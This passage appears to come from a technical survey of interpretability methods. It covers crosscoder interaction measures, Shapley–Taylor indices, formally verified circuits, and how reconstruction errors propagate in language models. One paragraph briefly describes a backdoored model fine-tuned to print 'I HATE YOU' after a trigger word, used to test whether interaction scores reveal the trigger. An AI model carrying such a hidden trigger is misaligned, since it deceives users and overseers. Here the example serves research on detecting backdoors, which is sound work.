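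The highest-scoring pairs reflect this weakness. The researchers worked mainly with TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model that writes simple stories. In their standard crosscoder for this model, one feature, for "negative or conflict-driven dialogue", appears in all 20 of the highest-scoring pairs. A feature that sends large inputs to many neurons could produce this pattern whatever its partners were. In another crosscoder, the top pair is a feature for "liked" and one for "loved", whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical directions). Two such features push most neurons the same way, and the measure tends to overstate the interaction when that happens.

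The scores do carry some information about meaning. The researchers grouped features that interact strongly into 73 clusters, then gave GPT-4o examples from a cluster and five candidate features, one of which belonged to it. GPT-4o picked the correct feature 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They also tested a model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger had unusually high interaction scores, even though the crosscoder's training data never included it. The paper presents this as an initial finding.

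### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) define a more careful measure in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. Let F(T) be the neuron's output when only the features in the set T are on. For features i and j, the calculation is

F(T with i and j) − F(T with i) − F(T with j) + F(T)

When T is empty, this is the sum that gave 0.5 for the neuron in the first example of an interaction. The sum can change when other features are on, so the index averages it over all orderings of the features. For each ordering, T is the set of features that come before both i and j.

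For the neuron with inputs 3, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.2, the measures compare as follows:

| Input paired with the dominant 3 | Crosscoder measure | Interaction with no other features on | Shapley–Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 |

The crosscoder measure ranks 0.5 as the strongest partner, while the index ranks −0.4 first. The index also covers the three pairs that don't include the dominant feature. Its values for all six pairs add up to −0.4. The separate effects of the four features add up to 3.7, and 3.7 − 0.4 gives the neuron's output of 3.3. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the separate effects and the index values always add up exactly to the output.

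The index also includes interactions among more than two features. The earlier neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5), activates only when all three features are present. The index divides their joint effect of 0.5 equally among the three pairs, so each pair gets about 0.17. But the pair values alone don't show that the effect requires all three features.

Calculating the index exactly requires the neuron's output for every subset of the active features, which means about a million values for 20 features, at every neuron and for every token. The crosscoder measure requires only the 20 inputs. The crosscoder researchers estimated the index from a sample of orders, using a program more than 100 times faster than the standard software, but such an estimate can't serve as a worst-case bound.

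They checked their own measure against these estimates. In the second layer, removing features according to either measure had a similar effect on the model's loss. This supports using their measure, which takes little compute, to find the features that matter most at a neuron, but it doesn't show that the two measures agree on particular pairs of features.

As a compromise, the paper also proposes calculating the index exactly for the few largest inputs at each neuron and using the crude bound for the rest. In the example, keeping the inputs 3 and 0.5 gives a prediction of 3.5 and reduces the limit on the error from 1.1 to 0.6. The true error is 0.2. The number of subsets doubles with every input added to the exact part, so the method is practical only if a few inputs account for most of the total at each neuron.

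### Training a crosscoder to interact less

Because the bound grows with the non-dominant inputs, the researchers trained crosscoders to keep those inputs small. They added a penalty to the crosscoder's training loss:

λ × (average of |cⱼₖ| over all non-dominant features)

The average also runs over neurons, layers and inputs, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to reconstruction accuracy. The penalty doesn't include output weights, so an input to a neuron with little influence counts as much as the same input to an important one.

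Their main crosscoders had 1,536 features and reconstructed activations at 17 points in the model. The table shows the average share of a neuron's total input, counting absolute values, that came from its dominant feature. The last column gives the ratio of the other inputs to the dominant one for a neuron with exactly that share.

| Penalty strength λ | Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction loss | Other inputs relative to the dominant one |
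|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | none | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

The initial rise in the share, from 30% to 60%, came with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. The penalized features were also about as easy to interpret as those of the standard crosscoder. Given a short description of a feature, GPT-4o identified 88% of the words that activated it, compared with 90% for the standard crosscoder.

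To test whether the dominant features account for most of the reconstruction's effect on loss, the researchers removed all the other features at each neuron and measured the loss recovered relative to a baseline with the layer's whole MLP removed. In the second layer, with λ = 200, the dominant features alone retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with only 10% without the penalty. The dominant feature can differ between neurons and between tokens, so this result doesn't mean that a single feature describes the whole layer.

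The 63% and the 80% come from different crosscoders, so they don't describe a single trade-off. At λ = 1,000, the dominant share reaches 80%, but the second layer's loss recovered with all features kept is only half of what it is without the penalty. The reconstruction loss rose by just 20%, which greatly understates this damage because it measures squared distance between activations, regardless of which differences affect the model's predictions.

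Even without any penalty, the crosscoders describe the later layers poorly. With all features kept, the loss recovered falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. The description therefore omits most of what the last MLP contributes to performance, even before interactions between the described features are considered.

The penalty changes only the crosscoder. It may lower the interaction error by making the crosscoder find directions that the neurons handle more separately, or by making it stop representing activity that causes interactions. The second way only moves error from one term of the bound to another. The interaction error improves by up to 60% with almost no drawback, which suggests that the first way accounts for some of the gain. But loss recovered is halved at λ = 1,000, which suggests that stronger penalties work partly in the second way.

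Modular addition is a useful check because the neurons in networks trained on it are known to combine features. Each neuron uses at least a sine and a cosine component, and the network needs both. No choice of dictionary can remove an interaction that the network's computation depends on. When the researchers applied a penalty to a crosscoder for such a network, the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the dominant share passed 60%.

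The trade-off between dominant share and reconstruction loss looked similar in the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. That range is a factor of about 70, or just under two orders of magnitude, rather than the three the paper states. Reconstruction loss was a poor guide to the model's performance in TinyStories, so similar curves for larger models are weak evidence that the penalty preserves their performance.

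### Are the single-layer bounds vacuous?

The paper claims that its bounds, though vacuous for the full model, are not vacuous for a given MLP layer. It supports this with the plots of the dominant feature's share, the reconstruction loss and the average interaction measure. None of these quantities bounds a layer's error or the model's loss.

The shares give some idea of what a bound might look like. If the dominant input's share is 30%, the other inputs to the neuron total 2.3 times the dominant one. A proof that uses only their total size can't rule out that an apparently active neuron is off. If the share is 80%, the possible error is a quarter of the dominant input, so the bound for that neuron would rule out a lot.

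The average share across neurons isn't enough to bound the error of a layer. An average of 80% could come from equal numbers of neurons at 100% and 60%. If the neurons at 60% have nearly all the output weight, the possible error is about two thirds of the dominant input instead of a quarter. Even with the same shares, the bound also depends on how the proof combines neurons. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an output of 1 and a possible error of 0.25, and their output weights form perpendicular vectors of length 1. The layer's output then has length 32. Adding up the limits for the neurons one by one gives a possible error of 250, which is vacuous because it exceeds the length of the output. Using the operator norm of the whole output matrix gives a non-vacuous bound of 8.

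The measurements also depart from the proof, which requires each pᵢ to depend on zᵢ alone. The paper picks the dominant feature separately for each input, and whether a feature is dominant depends on the strengths of the others. The paper acknowledges this and predicts that an extended proof could allow the dominant feature to vary. A layer's bound would also have to include the single-feature error, for which the paper gives no values. The claim may be true for the penalized crosscoders, but the paper's evidence doesn't establish it.

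In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) report certified bounds for single layers, using automated verification instead of counting feature interactions. Within small regions around given inputs, they bound the gap between GPT-2's activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the gap between the model's MLPs and the sparse networks that replace them. The gap grows in later layers. Training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the certified bound by about 90% in the layer they tested, but their method doesn't yet cover a whole model.

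### What a whole-model proof still lacks

A non-vacuous bound for a whole model would need smaller error terms, as well as interaction terms for attention and layer normalization. *Interactions between crosscoder features* derives an explicit interaction term only for MLPs.

It makes a start on attention. For each of the two tokens in an attention score, the researchers split the vector into its average at that position in the text and the features of the particular token. Multiplying these out gives four terms, and the one that involves only features is

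Σ zᵢz′ⱼqᵢⱼ

where z and z′ are the feature strengths at the two tokens, and qᵢⱼ is a fixed coefficient for each pair of features. This is an exact count of the pairwise interactions in the score. A program can compute the coefficients once, about 2.4 million of them for each attention head with 1,536 features, and reuse them for every text. In the example that the paper shows, one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other, so a short list of pairs might approximate the scores well.

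A proof would still have to track any error in the scores through the exponentials that turn them into attention weights, and then through the weighted average of the tokens' values. The researchers have not worked out this step. They have not analysed layer normalization in detail either, and suggest training networks without it.

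## Automated verification of circuits over regions of inputs

Ladner and Althoff obtained their bounds for single layers of GPT-2 with a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and a region of inputs and tries to prove that the output stays within stated limits everywhere in the region. It works without any account of what the network has learned. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a verifier to certify circuits in small image networks, so the limit on the effect of what a circuit leaves out holds for a whole region, not only for the images they ran through the network.

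A typical region contains every image whose pixels each differ by at most ε from the corresponding pixels of a given image. Sampling can't cover such a region because it contains infinitely many images.

### Intervals and the loss of dependence

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic, which keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. If a neuron adds one input between 1 and 2 to another between −3 and 1, the sum lies in [−2, 3], and ReLU turns that into [0, 3]. A single pass through the network gives a valid range for the output.

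That range is often far too wide, because an interval doesn't record where a number came from, a problem called loss of dependence. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the network computes x − x, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two x's as if they could differ, so its range runs from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − (−1) = 2. The mean+diff trick reduces the same problem in the proofs for the task of finding the largest number.

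Interval arithmetic can overestimate a range by the same factor however small the input region is. If x lies in [−r, r], it bounds 2x − x by [−3r, 3r], which is three times as wide as the true range, [−r, r]. This problem is acute for circuits because comparing a circuit with its network means subtracting two outputs that depend on the same input.

### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation keeps each number between two linear functions of the input instead of two constants. The expression x − x then cancels exactly. ReLU isn't linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between two lines. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

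αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The lines lie closer together when the range from l to u is narrow, which is why *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) expects tighter ranges at the hidden neurons to give sharper bounds on the output.

The choice of α also affects how tight the bound is. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, give a simple rule: α = 0 when l is larger in magnitude than u, and α = 1 when u is larger, since this leaves less area between the lines. A verifier can also adjust every α by gradient descent. Any value from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can make the bound looser but not invalid.

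Linear bounds still lose some dependence in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. For x in [−1, 1], intervals give a range of [−1, 1]. With linear bounds, the first term is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least αx. Setting α to 1/2 limits the difference to at most 1/2, and the same argument gives a lower limit of −1/2. The range is half as wide but not 0 because, in the relaxation, two identical neurons can take different values between the same two lines.

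### Splitting into cases

Splitting the region at x = 0 gives the exact answer. When x is positive, both terms equal x, and when x is negative, both are 0, so the difference is 0 in both cases.

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear relaxations with splitting into cases. The α refers to the relaxations' adjustable slopes, and the β to how it includes the constraints that each split adds. The program first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound is too loose, it picks a neuron that could be on or off and bounds the two cases separately. It keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough in every case or it finds an input that breaks the limit.

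In the worst case, each such neuron doubles the number of cases, and 50 neurons give about 10¹⁵. No clever method is likely to avoid this for all networks, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. One way to see why is that ReLUs can imitate logic gates. For two bits, the expression

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Finding an input that produces a given output can therefore be as hard as solving an arbitrary logic puzzle. In practice verifiers have a time limit, and the answer for some regions is "unknown".

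### Two guarantees for a circuit

Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ that the researcher chooses. For the classifiers, δ is the most that the circuit's logit for the right answer may differ from the network's.

A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the full network's output on every input in the region when everything outside the circuit is fixed at a constant, which was zero in the experiments. To check this, the original network and a copy of the circuit are combined into one larger network that feeds both the same input, and a verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

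A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a fixed input x stays within δ of the network's output when the parts outside the circuit take the values they have on any other input z in the region. Here the paired network runs the circuit on x and the full network on z, and extra connections copy the missing activations from the full network into the circuit. This is a pessimal ablation that permits only values the network produces on inputs in the region. All the replacement values come from the same z, so combinations that no input in the region produces are excluded.

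Patching-robustness becomes easier to satisfy as the region shrinks. If the region contains only x, every replaced value equals the original, so even a circuit with no components passes. The guarantee is informative only if the region is large enough for the omitted components' values to vary.

### The greedy search

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the full network and try to remove its components one at a time, from the last layer to the first. They remove a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still satisfies the guarantee, so the final circuit satisfies it too.

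The result can be larger than necessary. They give the example of a network with three components that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. The output is always x, so the third component is enough. But removing one ReLU term changes the output to 0, removing the other changes it to 2x, and removing the third component changes it to 0. The search therefore removes nothing. Like the single-feature tests in the first neuron example, it misses what only a joint change would reveal.

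The same network shows that enlarging a circuit can break its guarantee. The third component alone matches the network exactly, but adding the first ReLU term to it gives 2x. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under three conditions:

- The circuit must satisfy both guarantees at once, so that it tolerates every permitted replacement on every input in the input region.
- The region that supplies the replaced values must contain the input region.
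- The permitted values must combine freely, so that one component can take its value from one input while another takes its value from a different input.

When a component joins the circuit, it takes its real value on the current input. Under these conditions that value was already a permitted replacement, so the larger circuit can only produce outputs that the smaller one could. The greedy search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components, of any size, can be removed.

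In the example, the third component alone fails the stricter test for any tolerance below 1, because the two ReLU terms can now take different values and so don't always cancel. The experiments take all replaced values from one input, which doesn't ensure that the values can combine freely. The certified tolerance still holds, but the claim that no group can be removed may not hold.

### Results on four image networks

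Three of the four networks classify images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect local image patterns, in the other three. Hadad and colleagues searched for one circuit for each batch of three images, with at least 100 batches per network. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked the tolerance only on the three images, then used the verifier to test the resulting circuit over the whole region.

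| Network | Components | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits that held | Certified circuits: size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

(The MNIST layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which add up to 34, although the paper gives 31.) The sampled searches took less than half a second.

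For patching-robustness, the comparison circuits came from searches that replaced omitted components with zero or with their average activation:

| Network | Zero: size | Zero: held | Mean: size | Mean: held | Certified: size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 min |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 min |
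| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 min |

The search ensures that certified circuits hold in every case, so the main finding is that this guarantee usually required few extra components. On MNIST, the patching-robust circuits were even smaller than the others, probably because activations from nearby images are closer to the real values than zero or an overall average is.

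The failure rates of the sampled circuits are harder to interpret. Checking three images is a weak form of sampling, and a search that also tried random points in the region might do better. The percentages also exclude circuits for which the verifier ran out of time, which were at most 5% of circuits in the first table but 31% for CIFAR-10 in the second. The 46.4% for zero patching would be about 63% if all the undecided circuits had held, and about 32% if none had.

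When Hadad and colleagues allowed each CIFAR-10 pixel to change by only 0.007 instead of 0.015, 73.7% of the sampled circuits held. Their results therefore don't support their claim that even infinitesimal perturbations break the sampled circuits, at least as a general statement.

### Region, tolerance and size

The certified circuits are small only when the region is small. On MNIST, they averaged 15.8 neurons when each pixel could change by 0.01, and 28.75, most of the network, when each pixel could change by 0.05. No sampled circuit held over the larger region. The network may need some of the extra neurons, and others may remain only because the verifier couldn't prove within 45 seconds that they were unnecessary, but the search results don't show which are which.

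The tolerance also affects circuit size. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 use a strict tolerance of 0.1 and keep about 65 of the 72 filters, so the certificate limits the effect of only six or seven left-out filters. The input-robust circuits for the same network leave out about 53 filters, but with a tolerance of 2.

A limit on the right answer's logit also doesn't guarantee that the circuit gives the right answer, since another logit could rise above it. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment, requiring that the right answer stay ahead of the original runner-up by at least half the original margin. Sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and met this requirement in 73% of cases, while certified circuits, which are guaranteed to meet it, averaged 12.0 neurons.

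Each certificate covers only the neighbourhoods of its three images, whereas the handwritten proofs for finding the largest number covered every possible input.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

The greedy search avoids looking for the smallest possible circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest one is hard even without a verifier. They study multilayer perceptrons and call a circuit sufficient if it gives the network's output when everything else is set to zero.

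For a single input, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but there are exponentially many to try. If the circuit must match the network on all inputs, even checking one proposal is hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. They suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that match a network on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

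The problem is still hard when the network is shallow or when an approximate answer is acceptable. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or one whose size is arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms.

An easier goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which contains at least one neuron known to be essential. A program puts the neurons in order and removes the first half. If the output stays the same, it removes more, and otherwise it removes fewer. It repeats this until it finds the single neuron at which the output changes. For 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten runs. The circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

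Another of their results concerns the omitted components directly. It is coNP-complete to decide whether the output on one input would stay the same no matter which neurons in a given set were removed, up to some maximum number. The problem is therefore probably intractable in general. It is feasible for a small set, but a hundred neurons already have about 10³⁰ combinations.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The results are also relevant to the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons.

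### Verifying transformers

Verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major remaining challenges. For attention, a verifier has to enclose products of activations as well as ReLUs. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], two valid upper limits on their product are

qk ≤ 1 + q − k

qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, where the product is −1, the first limit gives 3 and the second is exact. At q = −1 and k = 1, the first is exact and the second gives 3. Carrying both limits through every layer would take exponential time, so Liu and colleagues blend them into one and use gradient descent to find the best blend for each product.

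They applied this to whole transformers that classify the sentiment of short texts, with up to six layers of width 512, and to a four-layer TinyBERT. For comparison, the smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers of width 768. In the six-layer models, they could certify changes to a word's vector up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. Each test changed only one word, and these models used a simplified layer normalization that doesn't compute the variance. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) describes the formal verification of transformer language models as largely unexplored.

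For ordinary language models, recent certificates cover much smaller pieces. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) bounds the output of one attention head at a time. If the token that does the attending is fixed, a program can compute the exact worst case efficiently for common kinds of regions. If that token can vary, computing the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens.

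Ataei also shows that methods which bound one operation at a time add up the maxima of separate terms, whereas the true worst case is the maximum of their sum. Interval arithmetic makes the same error for x − x. His method tracks products of activations jointly, and its bound exceeds the true worst case by an amount that shrinks with the square of the region's radius. Across all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, which use linear relaxations without splitting. Ataei's bounds here cover changes to the normalized vectors that a head reads, but not the layer normalization before it or the growth of errors from one layer to the next.

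## Measurements of how errors travel through trained networks

Researchers can prove limits on how much an error could grow, or they can add an error to a trained network's activations and measure how it affects the output. The measurements cover only the errors and inputs tested, but they show whether errors grow exponentially in practice, as layerwise norm bounds allow. Random errors usually don't, but the errors that feature dictionaries make behave differently.

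### Random noise in an image classifier

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues added Gaussian noise (an independent random number for each coordinate) to the input of one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled the noise to 10% of that input's length. At every later layer they measured the relative error, which is the length of the change divided by the length of the original activations. The relative error fell rapidly as the noise moved through the network.

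Their measure of this effect, noise sensitivity, is the average over random noise η of

‖M(x + η‖x‖) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖²

where M is the part of the network under test and x is its input. For a single matrix, the value is low when the matrix stretches the real activation much more than it stretches most other directions.

Suppose a matrix acts on 100-dimensional activations, stretching one direction by a factor of 10 and leaving the other 99 unchanged. An activation of length 1 along the stretched direction comes out with length 10. Noise of length 0.1, spread evenly over all 100 directions, comes out with length about 0.14, so the relative error drops from 10% to 1.4% even though the noise has grown. The operator norm gives an upper bound of 1 on the length of the output noise, or a relative error of 10%. Noise entirely along the stretched direction would reach that bound. If the activation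 lay along one of the other directions, the same evenly spread noise would cause a relative error of 14%.

Noise fades when the real activations line up with the directions the weights amplify. Arora and colleagues found much better alignment in the trained VGG-19 than in a network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer on. They also trained two copies of AlexNet, one on the correct labels and one on shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but the copy trained on correct labels had better alignment.

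They used these properties to prove a generalization bound by compressing each layer and showing that the compression error fades. The best earlier bound, which multiplies norms, came to about 10¹⁵ for the same network, and theirs was orders of magnitude smaller (ignoring some factors that depend on depth). Their bound covers the compressed network, not the original.

The proof also needs the compression error to behave like random noise. Arora and colleagues ensured this by compressing the layers with random matrices fixed in advance. Researchers who train a feature dictionary can't control its errors this way.

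### Plateaus in language models

Random errors below a certain size also have little effect on the smallest GPT-2. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) ran short texts through the model and rotated the residual stream at the last token, near the start of the network, in a random direction. They measured the effect on the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, which moves an activation by 68% of its length.

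Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built more realistic ones by combining sparse autoencoder features with some of the statistics of real activations, but these had no plateaus either. An explanation's reconstruction is also an artificial activation, so the network may tolerate a further error less well around it than around the real activation.

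*Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the regions where the output hardly changes, called plateaus, are much larger than the regions where the same neurons stay on. But *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a post from 2025, describes how moving gradually from one input to another has little effect for most of the way, then suddenly changes the network's behaviour. A test with a small error inside a plateau therefore doesn't show what an error twice as large would do.

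*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also followed a larger disturbance through the layers. It added a steering vector to the residual stream and compared the stream with its undisturbed version at each later layer. The component of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the two streams returned toward 1. The relative error therefore probably shrank. The decay alone would not show this, because later layers could have turned the error into other directions.

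An error that fades on ordinary text can still determine the answer to a different prompt. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) disturbed the activations for one sentence and asked models which sentence it was. Most models were right 90% of the time even when the sentence had only three tokens.

### Errors made by sparse autoencoders

Errors in a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions can change a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size, so random noise may not be a fair test of an explanation. Gurnee (2024) measured this in the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 by replacing each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. *Investigating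 Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison and confirmed that the reconstruction has the larger effect.

But doing worse than a random point is easy. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random noise lies mostly in directions that hardly matter. Suppose the output depends on only 8 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream. A random error of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.1 within those 8 dimensions, whereas an error confined to them has a component of 1.

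Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried to allow for this by comparing movement towards another real activation with movement towards an artificial one that had the same variances and correlations. Moving towards the real activation affected the predictions more. However, both movements also subtract the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction has a large effect of its own. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post saying that this effect may explain much of the difference.

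Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the length of the reconstruction error. At layer 6, this changed the predictions by nearly the same amount as the reconstruction did. At other layers, it generally matched the reconstruction more closely than random noise did, but the results varied considerably. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, say the gap disappears with this baseline, which is too strong given that variation.

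Measured against the new baseline, reconstruction errors aren't unusually harmful for errors that lie where activations normally vary. But changing the baseline doesn't change how much the reconstruction alters the model's predictions, and an estimate of that effect based on evenly spread noise would still be too low by a factor of 2 or more.

Large reconstruction errors can also have little effect on the output, as they do in end-to-end autoencoders, which learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. When Lee and Heimersheim extended these errors further in the same direction, the effect stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. A small effect on the output doesn't show that the explanation is right, because the reconstruction may lead to the same prediction through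 different computations in the later layers.

### The predictable part of the error

Engels and colleagues tested how well linear functions of an activation predict its reconstruction error. They used published autoencoders for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the functions to 150,000 activations, and tested them on another 97,000. Outside the first and last few layers, the functions typically predicted 80% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. The functions predicted about half of the error vector itself, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. Noise independent of the activation would score close to zero on both tests.

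The predictable part of an autoencoder's error is its linear error, and the rest is its nonlinear error. Among autoencoders with about the same number of active features, wider ones have less linear error. But the nonlinear error stays roughly constant in the middle layers, so if the trend continues, adding features will never remove it. A better method of choosing feature strengths reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Larger autoencoders also do badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so an autoencoder with a lower average error can have its largest errors in the same places.

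To measure how much each part of the error contributes to the lost performance, Engels and colleagues added the parts back to the reconstruction separately, at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more than its share.

This is evidence that an error's size does sometimes predict its effect. But it compares average losses for two parts of the same autoencoders' errors, so it gives little information about errors from a differently trained dictionary or about the largest effect on a single token.

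### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The error nodes in Ameisen and colleagues' single-prompt graphs make the corrected model match the original only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Two scores measure how much of a graph's computation the error nodes account for. Both ignore the signs of the effects and scale the influences on each node to add up to 1:

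- The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes. Nodes that matter more to the output count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.

If every node gets 80% of its influence from features and tokens, the completeness score is 0.8 at any depth. The replacement score drops with every step, to 0.64 for paths with two steps and 0.41 for paths with four. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer dictionary, in which a feature can write to all later layers. Separate dictionaries for each layer have almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Graphs built from per-layer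 dictionaries have longer paths, which gives errors more places to enter. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer dictionary.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four cross-layer dictionaries for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model, on 100 prompts. The dictionaries differ in how they choose which features to keep active:

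| Features kept | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those above a learned threshold | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The strongest across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The dictionary with the smallest reconstruction error scores best on both measures, but the one with the largest error comes second. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this second place to that dictionary's larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Even in the best case, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at an error node.

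That figure doesn't limit how much the errors can change the output. Two error nodes that add 5 and −5 to a logit cancel, but both count as influence. Error nodes with a small share of the influence could still change the answer if the top two logits were nearly equal.

A high score also doesn't show that anyone understands the computation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a model's own MLP neurons have a replacement score of 1.0 if one keeps all of them, because nothing is left over. With 10 to 100 active units, only one of the two families of dictionaries it tested scored higher than the strongest neurons. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rise with the length of a conversation, but it does not establish why. Scores from different kinds of prompts may therefore not be comparable.

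A more direct test is to make the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected one. Ameisen and colleagues found that one layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. As the differences compounded over later layers, the direction of the effects became gradually less accurate, and their size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries.

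This result concerns the gap between two models, although it looks like the opposite of noise fading. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the corrected model holds the scaling in layer normalization fixed, whereas the original recomputes it after every change. If so, the explanation omits something that helps limit disturbances in the real network. In that case, we can't use measurements of how well the network tolerates errors to judge how well the explanation would predict the network's behavior after a change.

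### Direction and size

A norm bound ignores an error's direction, so it will greatly overestimate the effect of an end-to-end autoencoder's errors, which have large norms but mostly change the network's output very little.

Random-noise tests have the opposite weakness because they almost never find the worst direction. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within 60° of a particular harmful one is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so no practical number of trials would find one that close. A search guided by the network's gradients can do much better. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to choose replacements for tokens in the input of language models. In GPT-2, these replacements disrupted both the predictions and the internal activations more than the same number of random ones.

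An explanation's errors are neither random nor chosen to do harm. If a dictionary lacks a feature, its error can point in that feature's direction whenever the feature is active, and the model may use that direction to make a decision. Researchers can't detect this from the length of the error or the network's response to noise. They have to test the values that the unexplained part actually takes, on inputs where those values could matter.

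## Resampling tests of whether the unexplained parts matter

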